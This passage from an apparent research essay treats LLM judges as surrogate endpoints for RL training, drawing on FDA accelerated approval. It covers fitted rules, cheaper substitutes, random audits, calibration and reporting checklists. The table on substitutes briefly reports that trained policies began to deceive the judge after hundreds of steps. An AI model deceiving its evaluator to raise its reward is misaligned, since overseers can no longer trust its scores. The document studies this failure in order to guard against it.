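The thresholds above assume that the developer knows the averages and variances, but the developer has to estimate them from past cases. Schultzberg simulated this with a 5% limit on the failure rate among accepted changes. With 100 past cases, the failure rate averaged 3.3%, but one fitted rule in five exceeded the limit. That share fell to 13% with 200 cases and 6% with 400. The worst rule in the simulations had a failure rate of 16.8%.

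Few teams have 100 paired training runs. The PPO experiment in *RewardBench 2* used 17 judges, and the 156 runs by Shang and colleagues used only 13.

Most developers therefore can't use the full rule yet. They can still use agreement to discard very poor judges, then train policies on the two or three most promising of the rest. Someone with a dozen past runs could fit the rule as a rough guide and set a stricter limit than they want, but they shouldn't treat the stated risk as a guarantee.

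### Cheaper substitutes for full training runs

Developers can get more data by replacing full runs with something cheaper.

| Substitute | Advantage | How it has misled |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | needs no training, so a developer can compare a hundred judges | in *RewardBench 2*, the judge with the best best-of-N score trained one of the worst policies |
| Small policies | many complete runs for the price of one large one | the best judge differed from policy to policy, even among small ones |
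| Short runs | uses the real policy and algorithm | some policies got much worse, or began to deceive the judge, only after hundreds of steps |

Each of these is a further surrogate, so two strong correlations can again combine into a weak one. If agreement has a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-N results, as in *RewardBench 2*, and those results have a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure) with results after training, the correlation between agreement and the trained policy's quality could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.96. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) makes the same point about using language models to predict people's short-term behaviour, and then predicting their long-term behaviour from the result. Each step adds assumptions that are hard to justify.

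A short run is probably the best of the three when the developer plans to stop training early. If the final run will last 200 steps, a 200-step trial measures the real outcome. Best-of-N makes more sense for screening a long list of judges, and for products that will use best-of-N. Small policies are useful for studying how judges fail, but they give weaker evidence about which judge suits a large model.

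To validate a substitute for the full run, the developer can evaluate a few judges with both. If the rankings differ, the substitute isn't good enough for choosing between judges.

### Why accepted judges need random audits

Once a developer relies on the rule, they run full comparisons only for judges in the middle range. They accept the judges with the largest gains in agreement and never learn whether those judges were better, even though these are the decisions where a mistake would matter. Schultzberg proves that the results from the middle range are consistent with any failure rate among the accepted changes, from 0% to 100%.

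This blind spot is dangerous if people start to optimise the agreement figure, for example by rewriting a judge's instructions until the judge scores well on the agreement test. Even if the relationship between agreement and the trained model's alignment stays the same, stopping at the first version that passes produces judges close to the threshold, where the risk is highest.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. In the seventh period, large gains on the surrogate stop helping users. The company keeps accepting about 19 changes per period, but 31% of them now fail to help, compared with a promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the changes that still receive a full test detects the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

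The remedy is to fully test a random share of the accepted changes as well. In simulations where the company audited 40% of them, it detected the problem 96% of the time, typically after three or four periods. The sample has to be random, because if staff audit only the cases that worry them, the results won't represent the others.

An audit of a judge means training a second policy on the old judge and comparing it with the policy trained on the new one, using the true endpoint. The developer can start using the new judge while the comparison runs. A team that changes judges twice a year should audit every change, because randomly sampling from so few changes would take years to reveal a problem. For that team, the rule would save time but wouldn't reduce the number of training runs.

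### Calibrating a judge's scores on a few human labels

Once a policy exists, a developer can estimate how good it is without having people grade every answer. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a small labelled sample to fit a curve that converts each judge score into a predicted label, optionally adjusting for the length of the answer. They then apply the curve to the remaining scores. For each new model, they label a further 50 to 200 answers and check whether the predictions are right on average. If they aren't, the developer should recalibrate for that model or decline to report an absolute score.

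The test used 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five model set-ups: a baseline, a copy of it, one with a larger model, one with different instructions, and one that was deliberately unhelpful. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1 nano, and the labels came from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer.

With labels on 5% of the prompts, the method ranked 99% of model pairs correctly, at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling every prompt. Averaged over all sample sizes, it ranked 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the raw scores, a modest gain. Calibration made far more difference to absolute scores. None of the 95% confidence intervals based on raw scores contained the true value, while about 95% of the calibrated ones did.

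The check on new models also worked. Predictions for the unhelpful model were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1, and the check flagged it. The three other new set-ups passed. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o-mini failed the check when it judged its own answers.

The main experiment used labels from GPT-5, so it shows that one model's scores can be calibrated to another's, and people might be harder to predict. None of the five set-ups was a policy trained against the judge. The closest was the unhelpful model, and calibration failed there. The method is also sensitive to the mix of labels in the calibration sample. When Landesberg and Narayan changed the share of positive labels from about 50% to 30% or 70% in another experiment, the estimates were off by 0.14. A correction based on the judge's error rates stayed accurate, but it was much less precise than the calibration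 method when the samples matched.

Calibration helps more with measuring a policy than with training one. A curve that only rescales the scores leaves their order unchanged, so best-of-N would choose the same answers. In this procedure, calibration mainly makes the true endpoint cheaper to measure in each training run and audit, as long as the developer labels fresh answers from every policy.

### Judges unlike any tested before

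Every step so far assumes that the next case will resemble past ones. Persson and colleagues, who study language models that stand in for people in experiments, argue that no one can verify such a surrogate for a truly new treatment without measuring the real outcome. Developers can test on old treatments whether the model's calibrated predictions match people's behaviour. A failure shows that the surrogate is invalid, but a pass is little evidence about treatments that work differently, so the surrogate is least trustworthy for the new treatments where it would save the most effort.

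Similarly, a rule fitted to both reward models and reasoning judges might still fail for judges that base their verdicts on a debate.

If agreement had predicted results across several quite different kinds of judge, as blood pressure did across several classes of drug, we would have some reason to expect it to work for the next kind. The doxazosin result shows that such an expectation can still be wrong, so a developer using a new kind of judge should run at least a small direct comparison. Persson and colleagues show that such a pilot is more useful when a wrong decision would have serious consequences, when the test costs little to run, and when the treatment is less like earlier ones.

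### Provisional approval in medicine

US drug regulators often have to act before this kind of evidence exists. Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the trial fails.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed 166 accelerated approvals that the FDA granted to cancer drugs up to 2022. By August 2024, 102 had been converted to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. Conversion took a median of 3.1 years and withdrawal 3.8 years. Only a third of the confirmatory trials supporting the 102 conversions showed that patients lived longer.

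The delays affect many patients. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, received cancer drugs under accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. About 17% took a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and 45% took one that was shown to extend life. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life, but more than two-thirds of that came from three approvals. Naci and colleagues also cite evidence that more than half of accelerated approvals relied on surrogates again in the confirmatory stage.

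According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, 18 of the 67 US cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed the deadlines for their confirmatory trials. Among 23 withdrawn approvals based on trials without a control group, withdrawal took five years on average and more than ten in the slowest case.

Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to help. In the data from Tibau and colleagues, conversion took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already running at approval and 5.6 years when it wasn't, though companies may also start sooner with their most promising drugs. A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to require an early start. The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) explains how the agency would apply the law. Targeted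 Oncology's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Confirmatory Trials for Accelerated Approvals* reports that a trial counts as underway if it has a target completion date, is making progress and has begun to enrol patients. The agency may be becoming more cautious about surrogates generally. In its latest draft guidance on effectiveness, it prefers clinical endpoints "when feasible", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026).

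A developer can accept a judge provisionally on the same terms. The comparison run should start before the new policy reaches users and have a fixed end date. It should measure the true endpoint, because confirming one surrogate with another would repeat a weakness of many cancer drug approvals. The developer should also decide in advance what result would make it return to the old judge, and keep the old policy ready to restore.

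### What to report alongside agreement

Trial researchers have agreed on what to disclose when they use a surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) lists nine items for a trial's plan. Researchers should name the outcome that the surrogate replaces, explain why they need a surrogate and say which others they considered. They should give the evidence that it is valid for this treatment and disease, or say there is none. They should also state whether the trial is large and long enough to detect harm, and how they will later check the real outcome. A companion checklist, CONSORT-Surrogate, covers similar points for finished trials.

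One item is to tell participants, before they enrol, that the trial will measure a surrogate. Manyara and colleagues found no published protocol that did this well, so they adapted one as an example.

No such checklist exists for judges in the work covered here, but most of the items carry over. A paper that reports a judge's agreement with people, and suggests using the judge for training, should also report:

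- the outcome that agreement is supposed to predict, and any evidence that it does so for this kind of judge, policy and training run
- who wrote the answers and who labelled them, with the agreement between people on the same items
- how often the judge accepts bad answers and rejects good ones, broken down by type of prompt
- agreement on the policy's own answers, including some from late in training
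- how many judges, prompts and agreement measures the researchers tried before choosing these
- results for every policy they trained, including those from judges that did badly, with the number of random seeds
- the individual verdicts, labels and training results, so that other researchers can combine them with their own
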